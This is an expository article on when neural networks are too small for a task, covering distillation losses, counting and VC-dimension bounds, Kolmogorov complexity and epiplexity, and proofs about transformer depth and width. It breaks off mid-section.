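# Model capacity and task complexity: when a network is too small for a task, and what distillation can do about it

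## What it means for a network to be too small

A neural network is a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called parameters. Training automatically searches for parameter values that make the function do some task. Networks range from a handful of parameters to more than a trillion, and larger ones usually perform better but cost more to run. Engineers therefore often train a large network, the teacher, and then train a smaller one, the student, to imitate it. This second step is called distillation, and the student often performs better than a network of the same size trained on ordinary data.

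How much distillation can help depends on why the small network performs worse. There may be no parameter values that let it do the task. Or good values may exist that ordinary training missed, in which case distillation from a teacher might find them. A poor result from training a small network doesn't distinguish between the two cases.

### Networks, size and capacity

Jiao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Error Analysis of Deep Learning*, write a network as a function φ_θ(x), where x is the input and θ is the list of all parameters. The input passes through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights and adds further numbers, the biases. Every layer except the last then applies a fixed non-linear function, such as replacing negative values by zero. The number of layers L is the network's depth, and the number of units in its largest hidden layer (a layer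 between input and output) is its width W. If the network has d inputs, one output, at least two layers and hidden layers all of width W, its parameter count is

(L − 2)W² + LW + Wd + 1.

In a deep network, doubling the width therefore roughly quadruples the count, while doubling the depth roughly doubles it.

The architecture is everything that stays fixed during training: the layers, their sizes, the connections and the non-linear function. Each setting of the parameters θ gives one function, and the network's capacity is the set of functions given by all possible settings. A function is representable if it belongs to this set, and training can only produce representable functions.

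Describing the whole set of functions a network can compute is hard for all but the simplest networks. Baldi and Vershynin (2019), in *The capacity of feedforward neural networks*, therefore also use a cruder measure, the base-2 logarithm of the number of different functions in the set. For example, a single threshold unit outputs 1 when the weighted sum of its inputs plus a bias is at least zero, and 0 otherwise. With two inputs, each 0 or 1, sixteen functions are possible. The unit can compute fourteen of them, so its capacity is log₂ 14, or about 3.8 bits. This capacity limits how much information training can store in the unit, even if its weights have unlimited precision, because changing the weights has no visible effect unless it changes the function. But it doesn't identify the two functions the unit can't compute, which is what matters to someone who needs one of them.

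A network has a capacity shortfall on a task when no setting of its parameters does the task to the required accuracy. Without a limit on size, a network can always be made large enough to avoid this. For any function of D binary inputs, Grosse's *Multilayer Perceptrons* gives a construction with one hidden unit for each possible combination of input values, wired to produce the right output for that combination. This takes 2^D units, which is more than a billion for thirty inputs. Theorems showing that neural networks are "universal" are of this kind, and they don't establish what a network of a given size can do.

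### What a task may demand

Some tasks mainly require a model to store information. A model that must give the birth dates of a million people, spread at random over a century, has to hold about 15 bits for each person, or 15 million bits in all. This is the task's information complexity, the fewest bits a model must hold to do the task to a stated accuracy. A parameter stored in 16 bits can hold at most 16 bits of information, and measurements on trained networks give much lower figures.

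Other tasks need little storage but many steps in sequence. To name the employer of the spouse of a book's author, a model must find the author, then the spouse, then the employer. Each layer works on the output of the layer before it, so depth limits how many sequential steps the network can perform in one pass. Depth helps only because of the non-linear functions between layers. Grosse shows that without them, any stack of layers is equivalent to a single linear layer.

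A task may also require the network to carry a lot of information at once. In a plain layered network, all the information that later layers use must pass through the narrowest layer. Baldi and Vershynin note that a layer of p on-off units has only 2^p possible states, and two inputs that produce the same state there must produce the same output. If each unit instead has b bits of precision, the layer can carry up to p times b bits. A network can therefore have many parameters and still be too small for a task. For example, a network with a layer of 50 on-off units cannot reproduce 100 arbitrary bits, however many parameters it has elsewhere.

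### Distillation and its loss

*Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) gave distillation its name. It treats a network's knowledge as its mapping from inputs to outputs, separate from the parameter values that implement it, so a network of a different shape could hold the same knowledge. The paper's training targets are soft labels, the teacher's probabilities for every possible answer. A teacher that classifies a photograph of a BMW gives a tiny probability to "garbage truck" and a much smaller one to "carrot", and the difference is information about how the teacher generalises.

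Such small probabilities barely affect training unless something enlarges them. The teacher first computes a score zₖ for each answer k and converts the scores into probabilities with the formula

pₖ = exp(zₖ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/τ),

where τ is the temperature, normally 1. A higher temperature flattens the distribution: if one answer is r times as probable as another at temperature 1, it is r^(1/τ) times as probable at temperature τ. Hinton and colleagues give the example of a handwritten 2 to which the teacher assigns a probability of one in a million of being a 3 and one in a billion of being a 7. At a temperature of 4 these become about 3 percent and 0.6 percent of the probability of the right answer, which is enough to influence the student.

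The student uses the same temperature during training, and its loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is

loss = α · CE(true label, student) + (1 − α) · τ² · CE(teacher, student).

CE is the cross-entropy, CE(p, q) = −Σₖ pₖ log qₖ, the average penalty for the probabilities q when answers occur with probabilities p. The weight α sets how much the true labels count, and their term uses a temperature of 1. The factor τ² offsets the shrinking of the teacher term's gradients at high temperature. Cross-entropy splits into two parts,

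CE(p, q) = H(p) + KL(p‖q), with KL(p‖q) = Σₖ pₖ log(pₖ/qₖ).

The teacher's entropy, H(p), does not depend on the student, so reducing the cross-entropy means reducing the KL divergence, which is zero exactly when the two distributions are equal. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) applies the same loss to language models at every token (a word or piece of a word), comparing the teacher's and student's probabilities for the next token.

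Many students train on the teacher's written answers as if they were ordinary text, without access to the teacher's probabilities. Dang, Just and Jia (2026), in *Capacity-Dependent Effects of Data Selection for Reasoning*, write this loss as −Σ log π_θ(y|x), summed over pairs of a question x and a teacher's answer y, where π_θ(y|x) is the probability the student gives that answer. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) places training on a teacher's written reasoning at the "hard-label end" of the same spectrum as training on soft labels. If the answers are random draws from the teacher's distribution, this loss and the soft-label loss have the same minimum given unlimited text. With limited text they differ a good deal. One soft label can show that the teacher is split 70 to 30 between two answers, while a student trained only on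 samples needs about three hundred of them to estimate that split to within five percentage points. Developers also often discard the teacher's wrong answers, which changes the target itself.

### Three reasons a student falls short

A student network may fail because it has too little capacity for the task, because training doesn't find weights that would work, or because the training examples don't show how the teacher behaves on other inputs.

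The clearest evidence that training can fail even when a student has enough capacity comes from students with the same architecture as their teacher, since the teacher's own parameters would be a perfect solution. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) distilled a small image classifier into another network with the same architecture. After 300 passes through the training images, the student's top answer matched the teacher's on 79 percent of those images, and after 5,000 passes on 83 percent. When they started the student from a blend of 37.5 percent teacher weights and 62.5 percent random weights, agreement rose to nearly 100 percent.

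A loss that stops falling may not mean that a network is too small. Sarkar and Deka (2026), in *Geometric Limits of Knowledge Distillation*, argue that a narrow student cannot carry all of its teacher's internal features and that this sets a floor on its loss. They distilled a language model of 410 million parameters into students of five widths. The narrowest ended at a KL divergence of 1.320 nats per token (a nat is about 1.44 bits), but the widest, with the teacher's width and depth, still ended at 0.586. If the rest of its architecture also matched, a copy of the teacher's weights would have had a divergence of zero. The students had trained on only about half a billion tokens. So a large part of the floor is probably due to training failure. The experiment does not establish how much of the rest is due to a lack of capacity, since narrow networks may also be harder to train.

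For the problem of unrevealing data, Dang and colleagues prove a tidy result about linear classifiers that learn from soft labels. If the teacher has weights w* and the student starts at w₀, unlimited training takes the student to

w₀ + P(w* − w₀),

where P is the projection onto the directions that the training inputs span. Suppose the teacher's weights are (2, 3), the student starts at (0, 0), and the second coordinate of every training input is zero. The student ends at (2, 0). It matches the teacher perfectly on every example it saw and can be badly wrong on others, although it could represent (2, 3) without difficulty.

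Hinton and colleagues trained their student on handwritten digits with every 3 removed. The student misclassified 133 of the 1,010 threes in the test set. After they raised its bias towards answering "3" by an amount chosen using the test set, it misclassified only 14. It had learned most of what a 3 looks like from the teacher's soft labels, which gave small probabilities to 3 on images of other digits.

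The causes are harder to distinguish when teacher and student differ in size. A stronger teacher can produce a worse student, an effect called the capacity gap. *On the Efficacy of Knowledge Distillation* (Cho and Hariharan, 2019) attributes this to the student's limited capacity, whereas Busbridge and colleagues attribute it to differences between teacher and student in both the functions available to them and their ability to optimise.

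### The floor and the excess

Let E(θ) be the student's error on the task with parameters θ, let θ̂ be the parameters that training delivers, and let E_min be the smallest error that any setting of the parameters achieves. Then

E(θ̂) = E_min + [E(θ̂) − E_min].

The first term is the floor for that architecture, and the bracket is the excess. Bottou and Bousquet split both further in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*. Their approximation error is the floor minus the error that even an ideal predictor would make. They divide the excess into estimation error, which comes from having finitely many examples, and optimisation error, which comes from stopping short of the best fit to those examples. In distillation, the excess also includes any error added by imitating a target that differs from the task.

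Distillation changes the targets, and sometimes the examples, from which the student learns, so it changes the learned parameters θ̂. It does not change E_min, which depends only on the task, the architecture, the inputs and the inference procedure (how the network produces an answer from its parameters). With those fixed, distillation can reduce only the excess, which is the error above E_min. This is true by definition, but how large E_min and the excess are is an empirical question.

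The lowest error an architecture can reach with any setting of its parameters, its floor, is usually unknown, but a trained student gives an upper bound on it. Hinton and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of 800 units on handwritten digits, and it made 146 errors on the test set. The same architecture made 74 when it also learned from the soft labels of a larger network, which itself made 67. The floor was therefore at most 74 errors, and the first network made at least 72 more than its architecture required. A poor student is little evidence of a high floor, because other parameters might do better. Showing that a floor is high requires ruling out every setting of the parameters, which is easy for a small enough network.

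### A worked example: XOR

The XOR function of two binary inputs is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Suppose a teacher gives the answer "1" a probability of 0.95 on the points (0,1) and (1,0), and 0.05 on (0,0) and (1,1). The student is a linear classifier with three parameters. It computes a score z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b, turns it into a probability q = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), and answers "1" when q is at least 0.5.

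No setting of the parameters gets all four points right. The scores at (0,0) and (1,1) add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2b, and so do the scores at (0,1) and (1,0). But XOR requires the first two scores to be negative and the other two to be zero or positive, which would make the first sum negative and the second zero or positive. The student can get three points right by outputting 1 whenever at least one input is 1, which is wrong only at (1,1), so its best accuracy is 75 percent.

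Distillation, however, minimises the KL divergence. The derivative of the cross-entropy at a point with respect to the score there is q − p, the student's probability minus the teacher's. Set all three parameters to zero, so that q is 0.5 everywhere. The differences are then +0.45 at (0,0), −0.45 at (0,1), −0.45 at (1,0) and +0.45 at (1,1). The derivative for b is proportional to the sum of all four, which is zero. For w₁ only the points with x₁ = 1 count, and −0.45 + 0.45 is zero; the same holds for w₂. The loss is strictly convex in the three parameters, so this stationary point is the one global minimum. The divergence there is

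0.95 ln(0.95/0.5) + 0.05 ln(0.05/0.5) ≈ 0.49 nats

at every point. A student that copies the teacher exactly on three points does much worse, because the equal sums force its score at (1,1) to three times the score at (0,1). That means odds of 19³ to 1, or 6,859 to 1, in favour of the wrong answer.

| | Teacher | KL-optimal linear student | Linear student that matches three points |
|---|---|---|---|
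| Probability of "1" at (0,0) | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Probability of "1" at (0,1) | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| Probability of "1" at (1,0) | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| Probability of "1" at (1,1) | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.9999 |
| Average KL divergence, in nats | 0 | 0.49 | 2.05 |
| Right answers | 4 | 2 | 3 |

The KL-optimal student answers "1" for every input, so its error rate is 50 percent, made up of a floor of 25 percent and an excess of 25 percent. The student saw every possible input and training reached the exact minimum, but the excess remains because the loss and the accuracy have different optima when the student cannot match the teacher. Softer labels would not help, because any teacher with probabilities p and 1 − p in this pattern leads to the same student, as do the true labels 1 and 0.

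Two hidden units remove the problem. In Grosse's construction, one unit h₁ outputs 1 when at least one input is 1, and the other, h₂, outputs 1 when both are. With the score

z = −2.94 + 5.89h₁ − 5.89h₂

the network gives a probability of 0.05 at (0,0) and (1,1) and 0.95 at the other two points, so its divergence from the teacher is zero up to rounding. It has nine parameters instead of three. These are weights that a person worked out, and they do not show that training would find them. *Approximation and Gradient Descent Training with Neural Networks* (2024) makes the same reservation about the approximation results for neural networks that rely on hand-picked weights.

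Changing the inputs also works. With the product x₁x₂ as a third input, the linear classifier can reproduce the teacher using the score −2.94 + 5.89x₁ + 5.89x₂ − 11.78x₁x₂, which has four parameters and requires no hidden units.

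## Counting proofs: the bits a task needs and the bits a network has

A few lines of algebra showed that no setting of the three-parameter classifier's parameters computes XOR. Nobody can do that algebra for a network with millions of parameters, but a cruder argument still works. It compares the number of functions the network can compute with the number of tasks it might have to do.

### The counting bound

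Suppose a network has P parameters of b bits each. That is Pb bits in total, so the parameters have 2^(Pb) possible settings. For a fixed architecture, each setting determines one function, so the network can compute at most 2^(Pb) functions. Usually it can compute fewer, because many settings give the same function.

Now take a family of 2^K tasks, no two of which have the same solution. A network that can do any task in the family needs a different function for each one. Therefore 2^(Pb) must be at least 2^K, or

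Pb ≥ K.

A network that is s bits short can do at most a fraction 2^(−s) of the tasks in the family. If it is 20 bits short, the chance that it can do a task drawn uniformly at random from the family is less than one in a million.

This proof does not depend on how the network is trained, so a shortage of bits is a capacity shortfall that no teacher can fix. The bound assumes that the network's only information about the task is in its parameters. A document in the prompt or a database that the model can search supplies bits that the parameters do not have to store.

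The same argument limits what a single trained network can write. *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?* (Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues, 2026) proves a bound for transformers, the architecture behind most language models. If a transformer's internal vectors have length at most r and its numbers have precision ε, then prompts of m vectors with d numbers each can lead to at most (1 + 2r/ε)^(dm) different texts. The number of possible texts grows exponentially with their length, so beyond a length proportional to m, most texts cannot be produced by any prompt of m vectors.

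### Ten million facts

Suppose a model must answer ten million questions, each with 1,000 possible answers, and the right answers are independent and uniformly random. One answer takes log₂ 1,000 ≈ 9.966 bits, so all ten million take about 99.7 million bits. To store them, a network needs at least 6.23 million 16-bit parameters or 24.9 million 4-bit parameters.

If the model may make some mistakes, it needs fewer bits, and Fano's inequality gives the number. Scarlett and Cevher (2019), in *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation*, state it as follows. Let V be the right answer, V̂ the model's answer, e the probability that they differ, and A the number of possible answers. Then

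H(V | V̂) ≤ h(e) + e log₂(A − 1), with h(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e).

The left side is the uncertainty about the right answer that remains for someone who has seen the model's answer. That person could resolve it in two steps. The first is to ask whether the model is correct, which is worth h(e) bits. In the fraction e of cases where the model is wrong, the second is to ask which of the other A − 1 answers is right. Before seeing the model's answer, the person's uncertainty was log₂ A, so the model's answer must supply at least

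R(e) = log₂ A − h(e) − e log₂(A − 1)

bits. For A = 1,000 and e = 0.1 this is 9.966 − 0.469 − 0.996 ≈ 8.50 bits. The facts are independent, so these amounts add up, and the model's answers cannot contain more information about the table than its parameters do. Ten million facts with 10 percent errors therefore need about 85 million bits, or 5.3 million 16-bit parameters.

A model that left out one fact in ten would save 10 percent of the bits. The formula allows a saving of almost 15 percent because an ideal code allows a choice of which facts to get wrong, and that choice saves the 0.47 bits per fact in h(0.1).

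Wang, Xu and Guo (2026), in *The Cost of Compression*, run the formula in the other direction, from a memory budget to the smallest possible error rate. For the ten million facts it gives these figures, averaged over all possible tables:

| 16-bit parameters | Bits per fact | Smallest possible error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 6.23 million | 9.97 | 0% |
| 5.31 million | 8.50 | 10% |
| 5 million | 8.00 | 13.9% |
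| 2.5 million | 4.00 | 49.8% |
| 1 million | 1.60 | 76.0% |

Wang and colleagues also show that codes exist that approach these error rates as the number of facts grows. But those codes can pack and unpack the facts by any method. A network has to unpack them with its own layers, so it may need more parameters than the table lists.

Their theorem also covers facts that never appear in training. Suppose the training data contains only eight million of the ten million facts. A network with 5 million 16-bit parameters has just enough bits to store those eight million perfectly, but it must guess the other two million, so its error rate over the whole table is at least 20 percent. A network ten times as large would have the same minimum error rate, because extra parameters can't supply facts missing from the training data.

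All these figures count the bits needed to store the answers but not the questions. A model needs more bits if it must also recognise when it does not know something. Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, consider a model that must tell a set of known facts from a vastly larger set of plausible statements. They prove that the memory needed per fact equals the KL divergence between the distributions of confidence scores the model gives to facts and to non-facts. If the model accepts every known fact and a fraction f of the non-facts, this comes to log₂(1/f) bits. Limiting f to 1 percent requires 6.6 bits per fact, or 66 million bits for ten million facts. Each further halving of f adds one bit per fact.

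Guo and Li add that a network has less capacity for random facts than its raw parameter count suggests, because language and reasoning need the same parameters and training usually favors them, as they reduce the loss more. Finding out what trained models store requires measurement.

### Fewer parameters, longer numbers

The counting bound applies to the product of P and b, so a network can have very few parameters if each one has enough bits. With unlimited precision, a single number could hold the whole table in its digits. Extracting those digits is the difficult part, and it requires depth.

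Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2021), in *On the Optimal Memorization Power of ReLU Neural Networks*, work out how far a network can go in this direction. ReLU networks are those whose non-linear function replaces negative values by zero. The paper proves that about √N parameters are enough to memorise the labels of any N examples, up to logarithmic factors, provided that the examples are not too close together. The construction has three stages:

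1. The network projects every input onto a line, so that different examples land at least 2 apart.
2. It divides the line into roughly √N intervals with roughly √N examples in each. For each interval, two long whole numbers among the weights list the positions and the labels of its examples, one after another in binary.
3. A deep, narrow stack of layers reads these numbers a few digits at a time. When it finds the position that matches the input, it outputs the label beside it.

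The network is 12 units wide and about √N layers deep. Ignoring constants and logarithms, it has about 1,000 parameters for a million examples with two possible labels. Each parameter needs about 1,000 bits, so the total is still about a million bits.

Vardi and colleagues show that this trade is unavoidable. If a network memorises N examples with N^(1−a) parameters, for some a between 0 and ½, each parameter needs about N^a bits. With a fixed 16 bits per parameter, the number of parameters must again grow in proportion to N, up to logarithmic factors. The paper leaves open whether standard training could find such a solution.

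Kajitsuka and Sato (2024) prove in *On the Optimal Memorization Capacity of Transformers* that a transformer can also memorise one label for each of N sequences with about √N parameters, almost regardless of sequence length. Their network gives every token a number, uses a single attention layer (the part of a transformer that combines information from different tokens) to average these numbers into an identifier for the sequence, and then looks up the label much as a ReLU network does. The parameters again need about √N bits each, or about N bits in total. This is close to the minimum, since N examples with two possible labels allow 2^N labellings. If each of the n tokens in a sequence has its own label, the number of parameters rises to about √(nN).

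Both results depend on the spacing of the inputs. Kajitsuka and Sato cite a 1997 theorem by Sontag that memorising N arbitrary distinct points, however close together, requires at least (N − 1)/2 parameters.

### Limits that hold at any precision

When parameters have unlimited precision, 2^(Pb) is infinite and the counting bound gives no limit. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension still gives one. A network shatters a set of m inputs if, for each of the 2^m ways of labelling them 0 or 1, some setting of the parameters produces that labelling. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set that the network can shatter. If it is below N, every set of N inputs has some labelling that the network cannot memorise.

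Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues (2017), in *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks*, determine this number almost exactly for ReLU networks and others whose non-linear function consists of straight pieces. If d(P, L) is the largest VC dimension of any such network with P parameters and L layers, then

c · PL log(P/L) ≤ d(P, L) ≤ C · PL log P

for some constants c and C. With the same number of parameters, a deeper network can therefore shatter a larger set. Threshold units, which output only 0 or 1, give no such advantage, and there the figure is about P log P at any depth. They cannot pass a long number from layer to layer, so later layers have no digits left to read.

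The lower bound comes from an explicit network. For example, suppose the network has 3,200 weights with 100 binary digits each, and it has to output whichever digit of whichever weight the input specifies. The simplest version of the construction by Bartlett and colleagues does this with 503 layers and 6,402 parameters. By changing the 3,200 weights, it can produce any labelling of 320,000 inputs, which is about 50 bits per parameter. If every parameter had 16 bits, the network would have only 102,432 bits in total, too few to produce every labelling.

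For networks of practical size, counting usually gives the tighter limit. A network with a billion parameters in 100 layers has a PL log₂ P of about 3 trillion, but at 16 bits per parameter it holds only 16 billion bits. The VC dimension is more useful in proofs about idealised networks. *Lower bounds on transformers with infinite precision* (Kozachinskiy, 2024) uses it to show that one-layer transformers must grow with the input to do certain tasks, even with unlimited precision.

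### Tables that follow a rule

So far the labels have been arbitrary, but they can also follow a rule, as in a table of ten million entries where entry i is the last three digits of i³ + 7i. This table is as large as the random one and has the same range of answers, but one line of code generates all of it.

Kolmogorov complexity makes this difference precise. The complexity K(x) of a string x is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x and stops. The choice of programming language changes K(x) by at most a constant that does not depend on x. Most strings have no short program because, by the same counting as before, there are far fewer short programs than strings. Fewer than one string in a thousand has a program at least 10 bits shorter than the string itself. A random table is therefore almost certain to have a complexity close to 99.7 million bits, while the table of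 cubes needs perhaps a few hundred.

Real data usually mixes the two. Vereshchagin and Vitányi, in *Kolmogorov's Structure Functions and Model Selection*, give the example of a record of the positions of planets and stars. A short description of it has one part for the laws of gravity and another for the particular starting values. In 1974 Kolmogorov proposed a function that shows how such a description divides. For each number of bits k, its value is the logarithm of the size of the smallest set that contains x and can be described in at most k bits. This is the number of bits still needed to pick x out of that set. As k increases, the value falls steeply while the description is capturing a regularity, and by only one bit for each bit added to the description once only noise is left.

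Achille, Paolini and colleagues (2019), in *The Information Complexity of Learning Tasks, their Structure and their Distance*, adapt this structure function to learning. A task is a dataset of inputs xᵢ with labels yᵢ, a model is a program p that gives probabilities for the label of one input at a time, and

S(t) = the minimum of Σᵢ −log₂ p(yᵢ | xᵢ) over models with K(p) ≤ t.

This is the best fit that any model of at most t bits can achieve. They define the complexity of the task as the smallest possible sum of the two parts, K(p) + Σᵢ −log₂ p(yᵢ | xᵢ). The model sees only one input at a time, so it has to contain the pattern because it can't recover it from the rest of the dataset.

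For N random labels with A possible values, S(t) is approximately N log₂ A − t, a straight line, because each bit of the model reduces the loss by one bit. Suppose that a rule of 10,000 bits gives the right answer for 99 percent of the ten million questions, and that the other 1 percent are random exceptions. A model of nearly zero bits has a loss of 99.7 million bits. The rule reduces this to 1.8 million, and each further bit of memory reduces it by one bit. A network could in principle reach zero errors with about 1.8 million bits, or 113,000 16-bit parameters, about 1/55 of what the random table needs.

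A network can save bits in a similar way when some facts follow from others. In a model by Wang and colleagues, each independent fact determines the answers to several questions through known rules. If each of one million base facts determines the answers to ten different questions, storing the base facts takes a tenth of the bits needed to store all ten million answers separately.

| Table of ten million answers | Bits | 16-bit parameters |
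|---|---|---|
| Independent random answers | 99.7 million | 6.23 million |
| One million random facts, ten answers from each | 10.0 million | 623,000 |
| A 10,000-bit rule with 1% random exceptions | 1.8 million | 113,000 |
| A 10,000-bit rule without exceptions | 10,000 | 625 |

The structure function separates memorising from learning. Achille and colleagues describe random labels as a complex memorisation task but a trivial learning task, since there is no pattern to find. No algorithm can compute the structure function in general, so they replace K(p) with an estimate of the information in a trained network's parameters. The resulting curve showed the expected steep fall followed by a straight line on common image datasets, and only the straight line on random labels.

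### Programs that must run quickly

Kolmogorov complexity sets no limit on how long a program can run. But a network with a fixed number of layers does a fixed amount of computation for each answer, and some tasks with very short programs need more. The parameter counts in the table above are therefore only minimums, and the count for the exceptionless rule may be far too low if the rule takes a long time to compute.

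Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, propose a measure with a time limit. Among all programs P that can calculate the probability of data X, and generate samples like it, within a time T, they take the one that minimises

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)],

the length of the program plus the average number of bits needed to encode the data with its help. The length of that program is the data's epiplexity. The second term is its time-bounded entropy, the part that looks random to an observer with that much time.

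A random table has high entropy and almost no epiplexity. So does a table filled with the output of a secure pseudorandom generator, a short program that expands a small secret key into a long string that no fast algorithm can distinguish from a random one. The pseudorandom table has a short description, and a network whose parameters contained the generator and the key could reproduce it exactly, so such a network would not be too small for the task. But a learner given only the table's entries has no feasible way to find those parameters.

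Finzi and colleagues illustrate the range with cellular automata. A cellular automaton is a row of cells, each 0 or 1, that updates in steps. An eight-bit rule determines each cell's next value from only its current value and those of its two neighbours. They trained language models to predict a row of 64 cells after 48 steps from the starting row. With rule 15, the models soon predicted perfectly, and both entropy and epiplexity were low. With rule 30, the loss never improved, so entropy was at its maximum and epiplexity was close to zero. With rule 54, the loss kept falling slowly, and epiplexity was high.

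High epiplexity from an eight-bit rule means that the best fast program is much longer than the rule. A model without enough time to simulate every step has to learn shortcuts, such as which moving patterns occur and what happens when they collide. In another experiment, with rule 54, some models wrote out intermediate rows before the final one, much as a language model writes a chain of thought. With little training compute, these models did worse than models that answered directly. Above a certain amount, they suddenly did better and their epiplexity dropped sharply, probably because they had learned to apply the short rule repeatedly. So the number of bits a model needs for a task can depend on how many steps it is allowed to take.

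Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity in two ways, one of which is a form of distillation. A student trains on text sampled from a teacher, and the KL divergence from student to teacher, summed over all training steps, approximates the number of bits needed to describe the trained student. This number can be far smaller than the number of bits needed to store the student's parameters. A student that stays close to its teacher throughout training has therefore absorbed little information, however large it is.

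The evidence for epiplexity is still mostly experimental. The paper's only proof that high-epiplexity data exists guarantees that epiplexity grows with the logarithm of the data's length, which is very little. The estimates also depend on the networks and training settings used. Epiplexity is also not a minimum parameter count, because the program that minimises the sum may make more errors than a particular task allows.

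### Families and single tasks

Counting proves that a network can't represent most tasks in a large family, but it doesn't identify which ones. It proves nothing about a single task, because an engineer could build any one table, even a random one, into the fixed wiring of an architecture with no adjustable parameters. The bound applies when someone chooses the architecture without knowing which table the network will have to represent.

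Proving that a particular table is complex generally can't solve this problem either. Under a theorem by Chaitin, which Finzi and colleagues discuss, every formal system of mathematics has a limit L and cannot prove that any specific string has a complexity above L. L is typically no more than a few thousand bits. Almost every table of ten million random answers has a complexity near 99.7 million bits, but no one could prove this for any given table.

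In practice the argument is still strong for facts such as birth dates and telephone numbers, where there is good reason to think the data is a typical member of its family. It is weak for arithmetic, grammar or chess, which have short rules. The size of network these tasks need may depend more on the work of applying the rules than on the bits needed to store them.

A network can also have more than enough bits for a task and still be unable to do it. A linear classifier with two binary inputs has three parameters, which hold 48 bits at 16 bits per parameter. Four bits are enough to specify any of the sixteen functions of two binary inputs, but the classifier still cannot compute one of them, XOR.

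## Proofs about depth and width

The linear classifier fails on XOR because it has no layer to compute an intermediate result. Much larger networks have the same problem when an answer depends on a chain of facts. A network may have access to every fact and still have too few layers to combine them.

### Two lists and one layer

A transformer represents each token of its input as a vector, and each of its layers updates these vectors in two stages. The first stage, attention, moves information between positions. An attention head at position t gives every position j that it can see a score sⱼ = (Qxₜ)·(Kxⱼ), where the x are the vectors and Q and K are matrices of parameters. The head's output is the weighted average

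yₜ = Σⱼ exp(sⱼ) Vxⱼ / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ),

where V is a third matrix. In the second stage, a small feedforward network processes each position separately. So the amount of information that a layer can bring to one position depends on the number of heads H, the length d of each head's output and the precision p in bits. The vectors x usually have length Hd, which is called the embedding dimension.

Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou (2024), in *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture*, consider a prompt that lists the mothers of n people and the professions of n people, and then asks for the profession of John's mother. This is function composition. One function g gives each person's mother, another function f gives each person's profession, and the answer is f(g(John)). They prove that a single layer cannot answer all such questions if

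H(d + 1)p < n log₂ n.

In the proof, three imaginary people split the prompt between them. Faye has the list of professions, Grace has the list of mothers, and Xavier has to give the answer. All three know that the question is about John. Faye and Grace can send messages to Xavier but not to each other.

1. Grace tells Xavier that John's mother is Helen. Faye doesn't know this, so her message has to work for any possible mother.
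2. With n possible professions, there are nⁿ possible lists. If Faye's message is shorter than n log₂ n bits, there are fewer messages than lists, so two different lists lead to the same message.
3. Those two lists differ for at least one person. If that person is John's mother, Xavier cannot tell which profession is right.
4. Now suppose that a single attention layer could always answer correctly. The three people could then use it to compute the answer together. Both sums in the attention formula run over tokens, so each sum splits into a part from Faye's tokens, a part from Grace's and a part from Xavier's. For each head, Faye sends d numbers for the upper sum and one number for the lower sum, which makes H(d + 1)p bits in total. Xavier adds up the parts, divides, and has the layer's answer.
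5. If H(d + 1)p is below n log₂ n, this contradicts step 3, so no such layer exists.

For 1,000 people, n log₂ n is about 9,966 bits. A layer with 12 heads, d = 64 and 8-bit precision can pass on 12 × 65 × 8 = 6,240 bits, so no setting of its parameters does the task. Peng and colleagues also show that a layer that falls R bits short gets at least a fraction R/(3n log₂ n) of the answers wrong, averaged over all possible lists and questions. Here that is about 12.5 percent. With 16-bit precision the layer can pass on 12,480 bits, and the theorem rules it out only for lists of 1,218 people or more. The layer may still be unable to do the task for 1,000 people, because the proof lets Faye encode her list in any way she likes, while a real layer can only send weighted sums, which are probably a much less efficient code.

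The head fails because it has to select which professions to read before the mother's name is available. Storage isn't the obstacle, since all the facts are in the prompt. With a second layer, the first could copy "Helen" to John's position and the second could look up Helen's profession.

If the precision p is unlimited, this bound rules out nothing. Kozachinskiy covers this case with the VC dimension. The proof uses a simpler task, in which the prompt contains a list of n − 1 binary entries and a pointer to one of them. The layer condenses the list into a few sums (one more than the embedding dimension), which act like the parameters of a small network that receives the pointer as its input. The list can contain any pattern, so this small network would have to shatter n − 1 inputs. This requires the embedding dimension or the number of feedforward units to grow as a power of n. The proof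 has to limit the feedforward units as well because attention with unlimited precision can pack the entire prompt into one number, and a large enough feedforward network can compute anything from that number.

### Trading depth for width

For plain feedforward networks, the best-known proofs that depth can replace much greater width date from 2016. Matus Telgarsky built a sawtooth by repeatedly applying the function T(x) = 2·max(0, x) − 4·max(0, x − ½), which takes two ReLU units and rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 as x goes from 0 to 1. Applying it 20 times produces a zigzag of 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 straight pieces, using 20 hidden layers and 40 units. In a network with one hidden layer, each unit adds at most one bend, so the same zigzag takes at least 1,048,575 units. Telgarsky proved that much shallower networks can't approximate such functions well unless they are exponentially large.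 Ronen Eldan and Ohad Shamir found a function that a network with two hidden layers can approximate at moderate width, while a network with one hidden layer needs a width exponential in the number of inputs.

Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, point out that these results cover either very shallow networks or functions that oscillate extremely fast. Proofs for deeper feedforward networks and better-behaved functions run into old unsolved problems about circuits. Chen and colleagues avoid these problems for transformers by assuming, as is true of most language models, that each token can attend only to earlier tokens.

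Their task is to compose L functions, where each step uses the previous result and a further item wₖ from the question:

i₁ = f₁(w₁), i₂ = f₂(w₂, i₁), …, i_L = f_L(w_L, i_{L−1}).

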